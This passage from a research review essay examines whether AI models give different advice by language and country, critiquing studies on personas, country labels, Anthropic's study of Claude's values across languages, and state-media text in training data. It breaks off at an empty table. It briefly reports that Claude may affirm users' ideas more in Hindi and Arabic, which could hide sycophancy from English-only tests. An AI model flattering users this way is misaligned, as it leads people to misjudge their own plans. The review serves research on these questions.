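| Parents' choice of degree; manager; doctor | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Eldest child's job abroad; reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Therapy; religious event | Religion | How important religion is in life |

The scores suggest that this is more than a labelling mistake. On the "divorce" question, where a higher score means more individualist, the United States scores 2.10, India 2.39 and Japan 5.00. It would be very surprising if Americans accepted divorce less than Indians do. The scores make more sense for the question about authority, since 80.6% of the World Values Survey's participants in Japan said greater respect for authority would be a bad thing.

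Advice about an arranged marriage therefore seems to be compared with people's views on authority, and advice about a wife's career with their trust in universities. We can learn little from either about what people in Nigeria or Japan would advise. Even the correct questions would have been only a rough guide, because how important religion is to people doesn't show whether they would tell a relative with severe anxiety to see a therapist.

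This undermines the average gap of 0.76 as well as the results for particular countries. The models gave users in Japan, Mexico and China almost equally individualist advice (averages of 3.68, 3.69 and 3.65). Japan looks like an exception, and China looks badly served, only because their yardsticks differ. Even Americans got advice 0.6 points more individualist than their own yardstick, so the gaps are poor evidence that the models suit Americans better than other people.

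### What the scores can still show

The judges' scores don't depend on the survey, and their average of about 3.8 still shows a lean towards individualism. But the wording of the dilemmas may have encouraged it. The wife says she doesn't want to give up her career, and the person with anxiety says they genuinely need help. An assistant that supported what its user wanted would look individualist, however much weight it gave to family duty.

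The workplace dilemma about the manager is the exception. The models scored 0.26 points below the yardstick, which Jeripity Venkata interprets as deference to institutions. That figure has the same problem as the others, but adding the yardstick back gives an average score of about 3.1, compared with 4.3 for the wife's career, so the models did give more cautious advice about the manager. Their caution may reflect the prompt's warning that open objections could seriously damage the user's career, rather than deference to the boss.

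The two judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575 between their scores. This means that about a third of the variation in one judge's scores matches variation in the other's. Averaging their scores reduces random errors but can't remove a bias they share. The judges also knew which country each user came from, so they might have scored the same advice differently for an Indian and an American.

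Nigeria provides a check on this because its unlabelled prompts were in English and identical to the American ones. The answers scored 4.17 when the judges believed the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they believed the user was American. The judges' belief about the user's country seems to have mattered little here, though it could matter more for India or Japan. The labelled Nigerian prompts were also identical in two of the versions, and their scores differed by only 0.01.

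When both the English and local-language prompts included a label, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. If both effects are real, translating a prompt shifts models in different directions, not always towards local values. But the effects are small, and Jeripity Venkata did not correct for testing three models. After a standard correction, Claude's result (uncorrected p = 0.017) would be borderline and Gemini's (uncorrected p = 0.034) would not be significant. The translated prompts also came from Google Translate, and the judges had to compare advice written in different languages.

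The country label had a larger effect than the language. In English, it lowered the average score from 4.23 to about 3.7. The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because the baseline has only ten answers from each model. For Claude, the margin of error on the effect includes zero. That fits Pourdavood's finding that a country label seldom changed an earlier Claude model's advice.

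### Korean, or English "as a native Korean speaker"

Researchers who want a Korean perspective without working in Korean often tell a model to adopt the persona of a native Korean speaker. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Jinhee Won and Xinlan Emily Hu tested whether answers from such personas can replace answers in the language itself. They gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 600 real advice-forum questions about work, friends, relationships and family. The study covers English and twelve other languages.

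One user complained that her boyfriend always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested she tell him that she wanted to improve the relationship and hoped he wouldn't take her words as an attack. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested she tell him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

The models also had to choose one of three kinds of action: confrontation (raising the problem directly with the person or an authority), disengagement (reducing contact or waiting) and redirection (taking a less direct route, such as mediation or reframing the issue).

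| How the model received the question | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Translated into the other language and back into English | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Other language, with an answer in that language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| Other language, with an answer in English | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| English, as a native speaker of the other language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

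On average, working in the other language reduced confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, while the persona reduced it by 1.8, about a third as much. Losses in translation probably don't explain the difference, because questions translated into the other language and back produced slightly more confrontation than the originals.

The results differed a lot between languages and models. On average, the models chose confrontation 23% of the time when answering in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and 28% of the time with the corresponding personas. Answering in German, Dutch or Swedish made almost no difference compared with English. The models chose confrontation 34% of the time in these languages and 37% with the personas. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 19% of the time in languages other than English and 30% with the personas, but two of the three Gemma models were slightly less confrontational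 with the personas than when answering in the languages themselves.

The personas also changed the written advice. Answers given "as a native speaker" contained more positive and sociable words than answers written in the language itself, but they were less concrete and helped less with planning. These differences largely persisted when Won and Hu reworded the persona, kept only the best translations or used a different LLM judge.

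Won and Hu warn that none of this is evidence about real speakers. They didn't ask any Koreans what the woman should say to her boyfriend, so the persona's blunter answer may be closer to what Koreans would advise. Their results do show that the two methods can't replace each other. A researcher who used personas to study how a model advises Korean users would be measuring answers that those users never see.

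### The price of an hour's wait

Many of the tasks in Arunasalam and colleagues' audit involve choosing something for the user, not giving advice. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, tested a choice of this kind in four languages. The user has arrived for an appointment and can get some money back by agreeing to wait. The model has to accept or decline on the user's behalf. The researchers varied the refund to find the sum at which each model accepted a 60-minute wait half the time. These are the results for four of their six models:

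| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | Over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |

GPT-4o valued an hour of the user's time twice as highly in Dutch as in English. In Arunasalam and colleagues' audit, the same model almost never paid $5 extra for fruit from a farmers' market. Since its valuation of time varied with language, this choice might also change in another language.

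Language may not be the only cause, however. Rewriting the English prompt in the first person, as if the user were asking for help, raised Gemini's price from €0.20 to €1.19 and cut GPT-4o's from €5.32 to €2.49. Because each language had only one translation, some of the apparent language effect could come from the wording. Cedro and colleagues also had no human baseline, so we don't know whether Dutch speakers would want more for their time than English speakers. The results do show that a price measured with one English prompt is a poor guide to what users get in other languages, or even with other English prompts.

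When the prompt gave the user's gender, most models changed their price by a similar amount for a man and a woman, so mentioning gender at all seemed to matter more than which gender it was. Mentioning any country could have a similar effect. Testing "I am from the United States" would have helped to check this, but Jeripity Venkata did not do so. Such an effect can't fully explain that study's results, though, because labels lowered the scores for most countries, but English prompts labelled as German scored higher than the unlabelled baseline.

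### Ten models with almost the same priorities

*Knowing But Not Doing*, by Huang, Qin and colleagues, found near-perfect agreement among five American and five Chinese models when they chose what Reddit users should do. This is strong evidence that a model from a Chinese company need not have very different priorities from an American one. If every model behaved alike, differences between languages would be easier to study, because researchers could test just one model.

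Models can still differ widely on a narrower measure, how often they choose confrontation. When Won and Hu asked models to answer in languages other than English, Gemma 4 31B chose it 46% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 19% of the time.

Huang, Qin and colleagues gave the models the Reddit problems only in English. To check whether this explained the models' agreement, they repeated a standard values questionnaire in Chinese. Each model's answers correlated with its English ones at 0.95 or higher. But the questionnaire measures only the values that models state, and in English those correlated with the models' choices at only 0.32. Stable answers across languages are therefore little reason to expect stable choices, and the study doesn't show whether the ten models would still agree if the Reddit posts were in Chinese.

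People's stated values and choices correlated at only 0.41, so the low correlation for the models doesn't have to mean that they are insincere. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing two different kinds of question. In the example with the separated parents, one option is to propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed. Many people would choose that because it is sensible, whichever value the researchers meant it to express.

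The study also gives a reason to be careful with personas. Four models identified which action fitted a given value with an average accuracy of 89%, but they did worse when told to act as someone who held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for achievement. If models are less reliable at playing a person with one clearly named value, they may well struggle to play "a native Korean speaker", a description that names no values.

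### Stated values and actions in twelve countries

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, examined whether the gap between a model's stated values and its actions depends on the country. Their prompts described situations in 12 countries and 11 areas of life, such as work in India or religion in the United States. For each situation, a model rated its agreement with each of 56 values. It then chose between two actions for each value, one that expressed the value and one that went against it.

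The researchers scored the match between statements and actions with F1, where 1 means a perfect match. Averaging their scores for two groups of countries gives the following:

| Model | US, Canada, UK, France, Germany, Australia | India, Pakistan, Philippines, Nigeria, Egypt, Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.46 |
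| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All seven models' actions matched their stated values less well in the Asian and African countries, although the difference was tiny for GPT-3.5. If this is right, questionnaires are a worse guide to what models do in the places English-only, US-based research is least informative about.

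The scores make the gap look larger than it is, however. GPT-4o's statements and actions disagreed in only 14% of cases, and GPT-3.5's in 19%. F1 is low because Shen and colleagues calculated it for disagreement with a value, which is rare. Suppose a model rejects 16 of 100 values in its statements and 16 in its actions, and 8 of these are the same. Its statements and actions conflict on 16 values and match on 84, but its F1 score is:

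2 × 8 / (16 + 16) = 0.50

Now suppose that in another country it rejects only 10 values each time, and 2 of them are the same both times. There are still 16 conflicts, but F1 falls to 0.20. The lower scores for Asia and Africa could therefore mean that the models contradicted themselves more often there, or could be partly due to the models rejecting fewer values. Comparing the share of conflicts in each country would help settle this.

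Some conflicts also depend on how the researchers interpreted an action. In one example about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction, though these are also ordinary tasks for a manager.

All twelve countries have large English-speaking populations, and the study changed the country named in the prompt but kept the language the same. It shows that a model's consistency can depend on the country, but it did not test what happens when, for example, a Nigerian user writes in Hausa.

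### Can a country label replace the local language?

The strongest evidence for using labels comes from Jeripity Venkata's averages. Across the eight countries where the local language wasn't English, labelled prompts averaged 3.73 in the local language and 3.70 in English. If every user stated their country, labelled English prompts would be a good guide to the average advice, though not to the advice from every model or on every dilemma.

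But a user who writes in Spanish from Mexico has little reason to add "I am from Mexico", so it is better to compare local-language prompts without a country label to English prompts with one. In seven of the eight countries, the labelled English prompt produced less individualist advice than the unlabelled local one. The difference was 0.55 points for Mexico, 0.45 for China and 0.40 for Japan. A researcher who relied on labels would overestimate how much the models adapt to these users.

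Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, found a similar problem with personas. They tested JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer to a question rather than writing text. Using the Values Survey Module, they asked it to answer as Saudis and as Americans, in English and in Arabic. Changing the persona from American to Saudi produced 87% of the shift expected from the two countries' published scores in English, but 62% in Arabic. For example, the Saudi persona produced stronger agreement than the American one that nobody should break an organisation's rules, but only in English. By writing the persona description in one language and the questions in the other, they linked most of the drop in Arabic to the language of the questions.

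Even the 87% overstates the accuracy, because it ignores errors in other directions. On long-term orientation, one of the questionnaire's six scales, the Saudi personas shifted in the wrong direction. JEV is also very different from an assistant that writes advice. Still, the result suggests that a persona or label tested in English may not have the same effect in another language.

Naming a country in an English prompt can also change a model's choice too little. For example, naming Japan barely lowered the models' tips. Testing a model only in English, even with a country named in the prompt, also cannot reveal that it refuses a question in Hindi or gives erratic answers in Farsi.

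Arunasalam and colleagues' results for the models therefore apply to people who write in English without naming a country, but may not apply to someone who writes in Korean. *CCD-Bench* (2025) has the same limitation. It tested models only in English, found that they tended to choose options associated with Nordic and Germanic cultures, and recommends using prompts in several languages to separate the effects of language from those of culture.

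Country labels are useful for finding tasks where a model's behaviour depends on the user's apparent location. They also suit tests of assistants that already have access to the user's location. But if researchers can run only one extra test for Korea, they should translate the tasks into Korean and leave out the label, because that is closer to what most Korean users would write.

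## Records of real use and users recruited in many countries

Records of real conversations show what people ask AI assistants and what answers they get, whereas researchers who write their own test prompts decide what an imaginary user asks for. Studies that recruit people in many countries add those people's opinions of the answers, which the records lack.

Most users live outside the United States. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 put the US share of Claude.ai use at 21.6%, with India second at 7.2%, so a study of Americans leaves out the people responsible for nearly four fifths of that use. OpenAI counted about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025, roughly twice the US population, so even if every American used it, about half of its users lived elsewhere. An English-only study leaves out fewer people than a US-only one because many users in other countries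 write in English, but nearly half of the queries in WildChat are in other languages.

### Three hundred thousand conversations

The largest comparison of languages in real use is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job or a conflict with a friend. The conversations come from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

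The researchers sampled roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, or about 15,000 per language. Equal numbers make it easier to compare languages, but English makes up only a twentieth of this sample, much less than its share of real use. An average over the whole sample therefore doesn't describe the typical user's experience.

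The list of values came from *Values in the Wild*, in which Huang and colleagues had a language model read hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude and name the values in its responses. This produced 3,307 values, and human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time. For the new study, the researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, reducing the list to 339. Claude then read each conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent, producing more than 100 million labels. It also labelled the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

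### From 339 values to four axes

Comparing 20 languages on each of 339 values would be unwieldy, and many of the values overlap. When Claude labels a response "warm", it often also labels it "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". The researchers therefore used dimensionality reduction, a family of techniques that find such patterns and replace many overlapping labels with a few scores.

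The real method gives each value its own weight, but a simplified version adds one point for each warmth-related value and subtracts one for each rigor-related value. A response with three warm values and one rigorous value would score +2. A response with two of each would score 0, and so would a response with none. A middling score can therefore mean that a response expresses both warmth and rigor, or neither.

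Anthropic kept four axes:

| Axis | Values that contribute most at each end |
|---|---|
| Deference and caution | Accommodation, adaptability / responsible communication, harm reduction |
| Warmth and rigor | Positive framing, encouragement / accuracy, transparency |
| Depth and brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance |
| Candor and execution | Intellectual honesty, humility / results orientation, optimization |

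The two ends of a scale aren't always true opposites. The Decoder reports that responses with more deference tended to have less caution, and warmer ones less rigor, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. So "more candor in Dutch" doesn't necessarily mean that Claude gets less done for Dutch speakers.

Together, the four axes capture about 15% of the variation in Claude's values that remains after the researchers control for task, topic and the user's values. The other 85% comes from patterns the axes don't capture or from labelling errors. Capturing 15% is acceptable for a summary of 339 labels, but it limits what the summary can rule out. On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the values contribute less than average, and the few that contribute most mostly concern how encouraging, careful, thorough or frank Claude is with people. Surveys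 find the widest differences between countries on religion and sexuality. If Claude gave duty to parents more weight in Hindi than in English, the four scores could easily miss it, and users of two languages with identical profiles might still get different advice about an arranged marriage.

### Comparing similar requests

People don't use every language for the same things, and this alone could make Claude look warmer in one of them. Suppose that 60% of Hindi conversations are about relationships and 40% about business, and that in Russian it is the other way round. Claude is warm in 80% of conversations about relationships and 30% of those about business, whichever language it is using. The overall figures are:

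Hindi: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60

Russian: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.50

Claude appears 10 points warmer in Hindi, though it treats the same request identically in both languages. Controlling for topic removes this difference, because it compares relationship conversations in one language with relationship conversations in the other. Anthropic controlled for task, topic and the values users expressed. If Hindi speakers write more warmly and Claude responds in kind, controlling for users' values should remove that difference too.

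Finding out whether Claude handles the same kind of request differently in Hindi requires these controls. The uncontrolled figure is better for measuring how warm Claude is to Hindi speakers in practice, because it includes warmth prompted by the users' own tone.

The controls don't make conversations in different languages as comparable as translations of the same prompt would be. Two conversations may share a task and a topic but differ in other important details, such as the quality of the business plan being discussed. Anthropic also names age, profession and region as possible influences on the values Claude expresses, and suggests studying them next. Many Indians can write to Claude in either Hindi or English, and those who choose Hindi may differ in schooling and work from those who choose English, which could explain some of the apparent effect of Hindi. Comparing Hindi and English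 conversations from India alone would hold the country constant, but the two groups of users could still differ in these ways.

### English at the end of the scale

Claude's values varied most between languages on two axes, warmth and rigor, and candor and execution. The other two were more stable. These are the languages that Anthropic names at the ends of each axis:

| Axis | Strongest lean one way | Strongest lean the other way |
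|---|---|---|
| Warmth and rigor | Warmth: Hindi, Arabic | Rigor: English, Russian |
| Candor and execution | Candor: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |
| Deference and caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Depth and brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, humorous and playful, and more often affirmed people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Dutch, it tended to admit its errors.

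English is at or near one end on three of the four axes, so researchers who studied Claude only in English would see it when it is unusually cautious, thorough and rigorous by its own standards. Henrich and colleagues made a similar point about American participants. The pattern also suggests which way English-only results might be wrong. For example, if Claude affirms people's ideas more readily in Hindi and Arabic, an English test for sycophancy would probably underestimate how often it flatters users of those languages.

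Each conversation's position on an axis is relative to the sample average, so "leans towards warmth in Arabic" means warmer than that average. Claude could be quite rigorous in Arabic and still be at the warm end.

### Small averages, wide overlap

Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation across conversations, though still detectable. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigor, a gap of 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the models didn't differ. Two languages as far apart as these models would overlap just as much, so one Hindi speaker's conversation would be very weak evidence of whether Claude is warmer in Hindi.

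Small averages also make rankings less reliable. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous of the three models, but its figures suggest that Opus 4.6 is. Each model contributed about the same number of conversations, so their positions should average about zero, as they do on the deference and depth axes. Opus 4.6 is at 0.10 towards rigor and the third model is at 0.17 towards warmth, so Opus 4.7 should be at about 0.07 towards rigor. Rounding wouldn't account for the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The order of two neighbouring languages, such as Hindi and Arabic at the warm end, may be no more reliable.

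Even so, a small average difference can matter when it affects millions of people. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may form different impressions of its quality because of how Claude frames its assessment. The Hindi speaker might then be more likely to invest in a weak plan, or the Russian speaker to abandon a good one.

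### Claude as the judge of Claude

Sonnet 4.6 assigned the value labels, according to The Decoder, and was also one of the three models studied. It might therefore have missed values that are common in its own responses. This would distort the comparison between languages more if the errors were uneven. For example, if Sonnet detected encouragement more readily in Hindi than in Russian, it could create a difference that isn't in the responses, whereas missing encouragement equally often in every language would leave their order unchanged.

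This could happen with politeness. Hindi has several words for "you" that convey different degrees of respect, and a writer has to choose one even in an ordinary sentence. English has no such choice. An LLM judge might mark a Hindi reply as polite because it contains a respectful pronoun that any competent writer would have used. A failure of measurement invariance is a less convincing explanation for differences in humour or in praise of the user's work, because grammar doesn't require either.

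Anthropic tested for such bias. According to The Decoder, researchers reviewed labels by hand and translated 800 conversations into eight languages. A translated conversation should keep its values, so labels that change with the translation suggest a problem with the judge. But a translator can also make a reply more or less warm, which makes changed labels hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't rule out that some bias between languages remains.

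The short descriptions of behaviour, such as "challenging assumptions", need more caution than the counts. Claude writes a note on how it expressed each value, and the study groups and summarises these notes. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises outside users of the company's conversation-analysis tool to treat Claude-written descriptions as interpretations, not objective measurements. It warns that when a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even if there is little evidence. Labelling a value as present or absent mostly avoids this problem, because Claude can always answer "absent".

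The guidance arose from a pilot in which Anthropic let laboratories at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how people use Claude. Anthropic removed every answer to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading. A question about "warmth" or "deference" that works in English could also produce misleading descriptions when Claude applies it to Arabic, and the error might go unnoticed.

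### A company studying its own product

Anthropic chose the sample, built the tool, trained the model that did the labelling and published the findings. It points out that the profiles match what users and staff say about the models. For example, Claude.ai users have remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than others, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm when it launched. This agreement is some evidence that the axes reflect real behaviour, but The Decoder rightly objects that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. The comparison also covers only differences between models. To support the language findings in the same way, researchers would need to ask people who use Claude in both Hindi and English whether they notice the difference.

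The company's self-interest is a weaker reason to doubt these findings than the difficulty of checking them. A company trying to advertise its product would be unlikely to report that the product treats people differently by language in ways the company "didn't deliberately choose". But no outsider can read the conversations, and publishing them would expose users' private lives.

In the pilot, the Stanford and Oxford groups each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR received results from a similar number of conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The groups wrote their own questions and could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. But they received only counts and Claude's summaries, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic reviewed this material first and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's summaries.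 An outside team with such access could repeat the language study using different labels, though it would still have to rely on Claude's reading of each conversation.

The groups first tried out their questions on WildChat, which anyone can download. Researchers could check the value labels the same way, by having speakers of Hindi, Arabic and Russian label a few hundred of its conversations and comparing their labels with Claude's. This would test Claude's labeling without exposing private conversations, but it wouldn't reproduce the Claude.ai results, because WildChat's conversations are with other companies' models.

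### Adaptation or uneven service

Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation between languages is desirable. Languages have different conversational norms, so Claude may be adapting as a considerate person would. Or its training may have worked better in some languages than in others, perhaps because there was more data in them. In that case, some people would be getting an assistant further from the one Anthropic intended. The constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, asks for warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't say how they should vary by language.

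Records of use alone can't show whether a difference between languages is cultural adaptation or a failing, because both can produce the same pattern. Suppose Claude corrects fewer details in Arabic than in English. It could be adapting, if Arabic speakers generally prefer indirect correction, or it could be spotting fewer mistakes in Arabic. Researchers could test this by giving Claude the same flawed plan in both languages and counting the flaws it mentions, however gently. Adaptation would be the more likely explanation if Claude mentioned every flaw in Arabic but in softer words. If it left some out, politeness would not be a good justification.

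The study didn't ask users whether they welcome the difference, and it didn't measure their wellbeing or their trust in Claude. Anthropic proposes to interview users about both and compare their answers with the values Claude expressed. It already interviews people on a large scale, and its *Societal Impacts* page lists a study called "What 81,000 people want". Knowing people's general wishes would be of limited help, because someone in Delhi may ask for an honest assistant and still dislike the blunt reply that a Russian speaker gets.

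### Letting people in many countries rate the answers

Other researchers have recruited people and asked them to judge particular responses. The best-known example is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from an AI model, then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the participant's values or a subject on which people in their community disagree.

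At the start of each conversation, several models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. People in one country may give higher ratings than people in another regardless of what they are rating, but because each participant rated several answers to the same message, researchers can compare which answers people preferred. For example, someone who rates two answers 90 and 80 has the same preference as someone who rates them 60 and 50.

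Participants' preferences depended partly on where they lived, and the models ranked differently from region to region. A developer who consulted only Americans could therefore pick a different model from one who consulted people in Africa or Asia. This doesn't prove that culture caused the differences, because participants chose what to talk about, and a model could do better in one region because people there raised subjects it handled well. To separate the effect of taste from that of topic, people in every region would have to rate the same answers to the same messages.

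PRISM also has few participants from most of its countries. Several hundred of its 1,500 participants belong to samples chosen to match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. An even split across all 75 countries would give 20 people each, so the remaining countries average fewer than that. This may be enough to compare broad regions, but it is too few to tell us much about Kenya or Vietnam. Participants also needed good English, which excludes the people for whom a Hindi or Arabic response matters most.

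For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a larger study of fewer countries, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 leading models did. The team therefore argues that the usual way of collecting preferences, in which people choose among several answers from existing models, can't reveal what many of them want. If all four answers to a question about leaving home put the user's own wishes first, an Indian participant who would have put the parents first can't express that preference, and whichever answer they pick would look like approval of the models' shared priorities.

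The same team later collected almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages, using candidate answers that were deliberately more varied. Its method could help answer the open question about Claude. Researchers could show Hindi speakers a warm and a rigorous reply to the same business plan, both in Hindi and with the same criticisms, then repeat the test in Russian with Russian speakers. If Hindi speakers preferred the warm reply and Russian speakers the rigorous one, the pattern in the records would look more like adaptation. If both groups preferred the rigorous reply, the pattern would go against Hindi speakers' preferences.

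Studies like these provide a human baseline outside the United States, but it differs in kind from the one in Arunasalam and colleagues' audit. Their hundred Americans did the tasks themselves, whereas PRISM's participants judged a model's responses. What people do and what they rate highly can differ, because people don't always want an assistant that behaves as they do. A shopper who always buys the cheapest fruit may be glad of an assistant that suggests the farmers' market, and a blunt manager may want help writing gentler emails. Ratings are the better guide to which responses people like, but researchers would still need to ask people in India to do the tasks to find out whether the models' choices match theirs.

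Preference is also a limited standard, because people may like praise that leaves them worse at judging their own plans, as the American experiments on flattery suggest. A study in several countries would therefore have to measure what people decide after reading a reply as well as how much they enjoyed it.

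## Why the language of a request changes the answer

Anthropic doesn't know why Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian, but it suggests that uneven amounts of training data may be part of the reason. If researchers knew the cause, they might be able to predict a model's behaviour in another language from its behaviour in English. For example, a shortage of training text should affect answers in Hausa much more than answers in French.

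In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Differences between its answers in different languages could come from either stage, or from the way the finished model processes text.

### The amount of text in each language

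Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, compiled 1,320 questions about culture that name no country, such as which traditional dances exist. They asked eight models these questions in 24 languages and told each model to choose a place itself.

The models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official, from 43% of the time for Command-R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Otherwise they most often chose Japan, followed by the United States. Japan led for five models, the United States led for two, and the two tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

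English had the lowest share of answers about countries associated with the language, 31%, although it is an official language in dozens of countries. Assamese had the highest share, 83%. An English-only test would therefore understate how often answers are about countries associated with the language of the request.

The models also named more countries in languages with more web text. They averaged 157 countries in English and 38 in Amharic, and the average had a rank correlation of 0.84 with each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. One explanation is that the models have seen little Amharic text, much of it presumably about Ethiopia, so they have few other countries to draw on. Another is that someone who asks in Amharic is very likely Ethiopian, while someone who asks in English could be from anywhere.

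Japanese helps to separate these explanations, because it has plenty of text but only one home country. The models chose Japan 59% of the time when asked in Japanese, but Spain 78% of the time when asked in Basque. The amount of text may therefore matter independently of the number of home countries, though two languages are too few to be sure. Neither explanation accounts for why the models often chose Japan in languages with no connection to it.

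### The content of the text

Even with equal amounts of text, two languages could lead to different answers if their texts express different views. The best evidence for this comes from *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* study by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). They first searched a public collection of training text for passages that overlapped with Chinese state-coordinated news. The news came from articles the government had scripted and from an app that teaches official ideology.

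The team found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this text in place. Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of the distinctive phrases the team tested, which suggests that the models' training data included such text.

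To test whether state-controlled news in training data changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model, extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then gave each version the same further training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had smaller effects. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

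This is strong evidence that the training text affects a model's answers, because the researchers changed the text and the answers changed with it. It also shows that later training in English doesn't necessarily remove what a model has learned from Chinese text. But Llama 2 had seen little Chinese beforehand, so the same articles might have less effect on a model that had seen more.

The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, which were unlabelled and had been translated into one language. On questions about Chinese politics, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was about 50%, so the Chinese answers weren't more positive about everything. Larger models showed the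 same pattern when an LLM was used as the judge, including Claude Opus (88.2%) and GPT-4o (84.0%), and questions from real users gave similar results.

The team then looked at 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the local language tended to favour those in power more, compared with their answers in English. This is only a correlation, but it isn't limited to old models. The researchers' own summary in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

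Politics is unusual because governments have a strong reason to publish large amounts of text about it online. Chinese documents about football or the weather matched state news no more often than documents in the collection as a whole. State media therefore can't explain why models recommend less confrontation in Korean than in English. Other kinds of text might have a similar influence, but to find out, researchers would need to know what people write in Korean about quarrels with a boyfriend, and they can't learn that from English results.

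Text in one language can also affect how a model represents another. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models from scratch, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts fell on scales such as red to white. The position of a wedding dress, for example, might differ in a model that has also learned Chinese. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language changed the positions more than retraining with a different random seed did. The team didn't test what the models would write, so the effect on advice is unknown, but a model's English answers may depend partly on its training text in other languages.

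### Prompt language or country of origin

A Chinese prompt and a Chinese developer could each make a model more favourable to China. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) separated these effects by giving two American and two Chinese models 36,000 writing requests in English and Chinese. The requests covered 60 political issues, half concerning China and half the United States. The table shows the combined share of answers that an LLM judge labelled mostly or entirely negative.

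| Model | China, in English | China, in Chinese | United States, in English | United States, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
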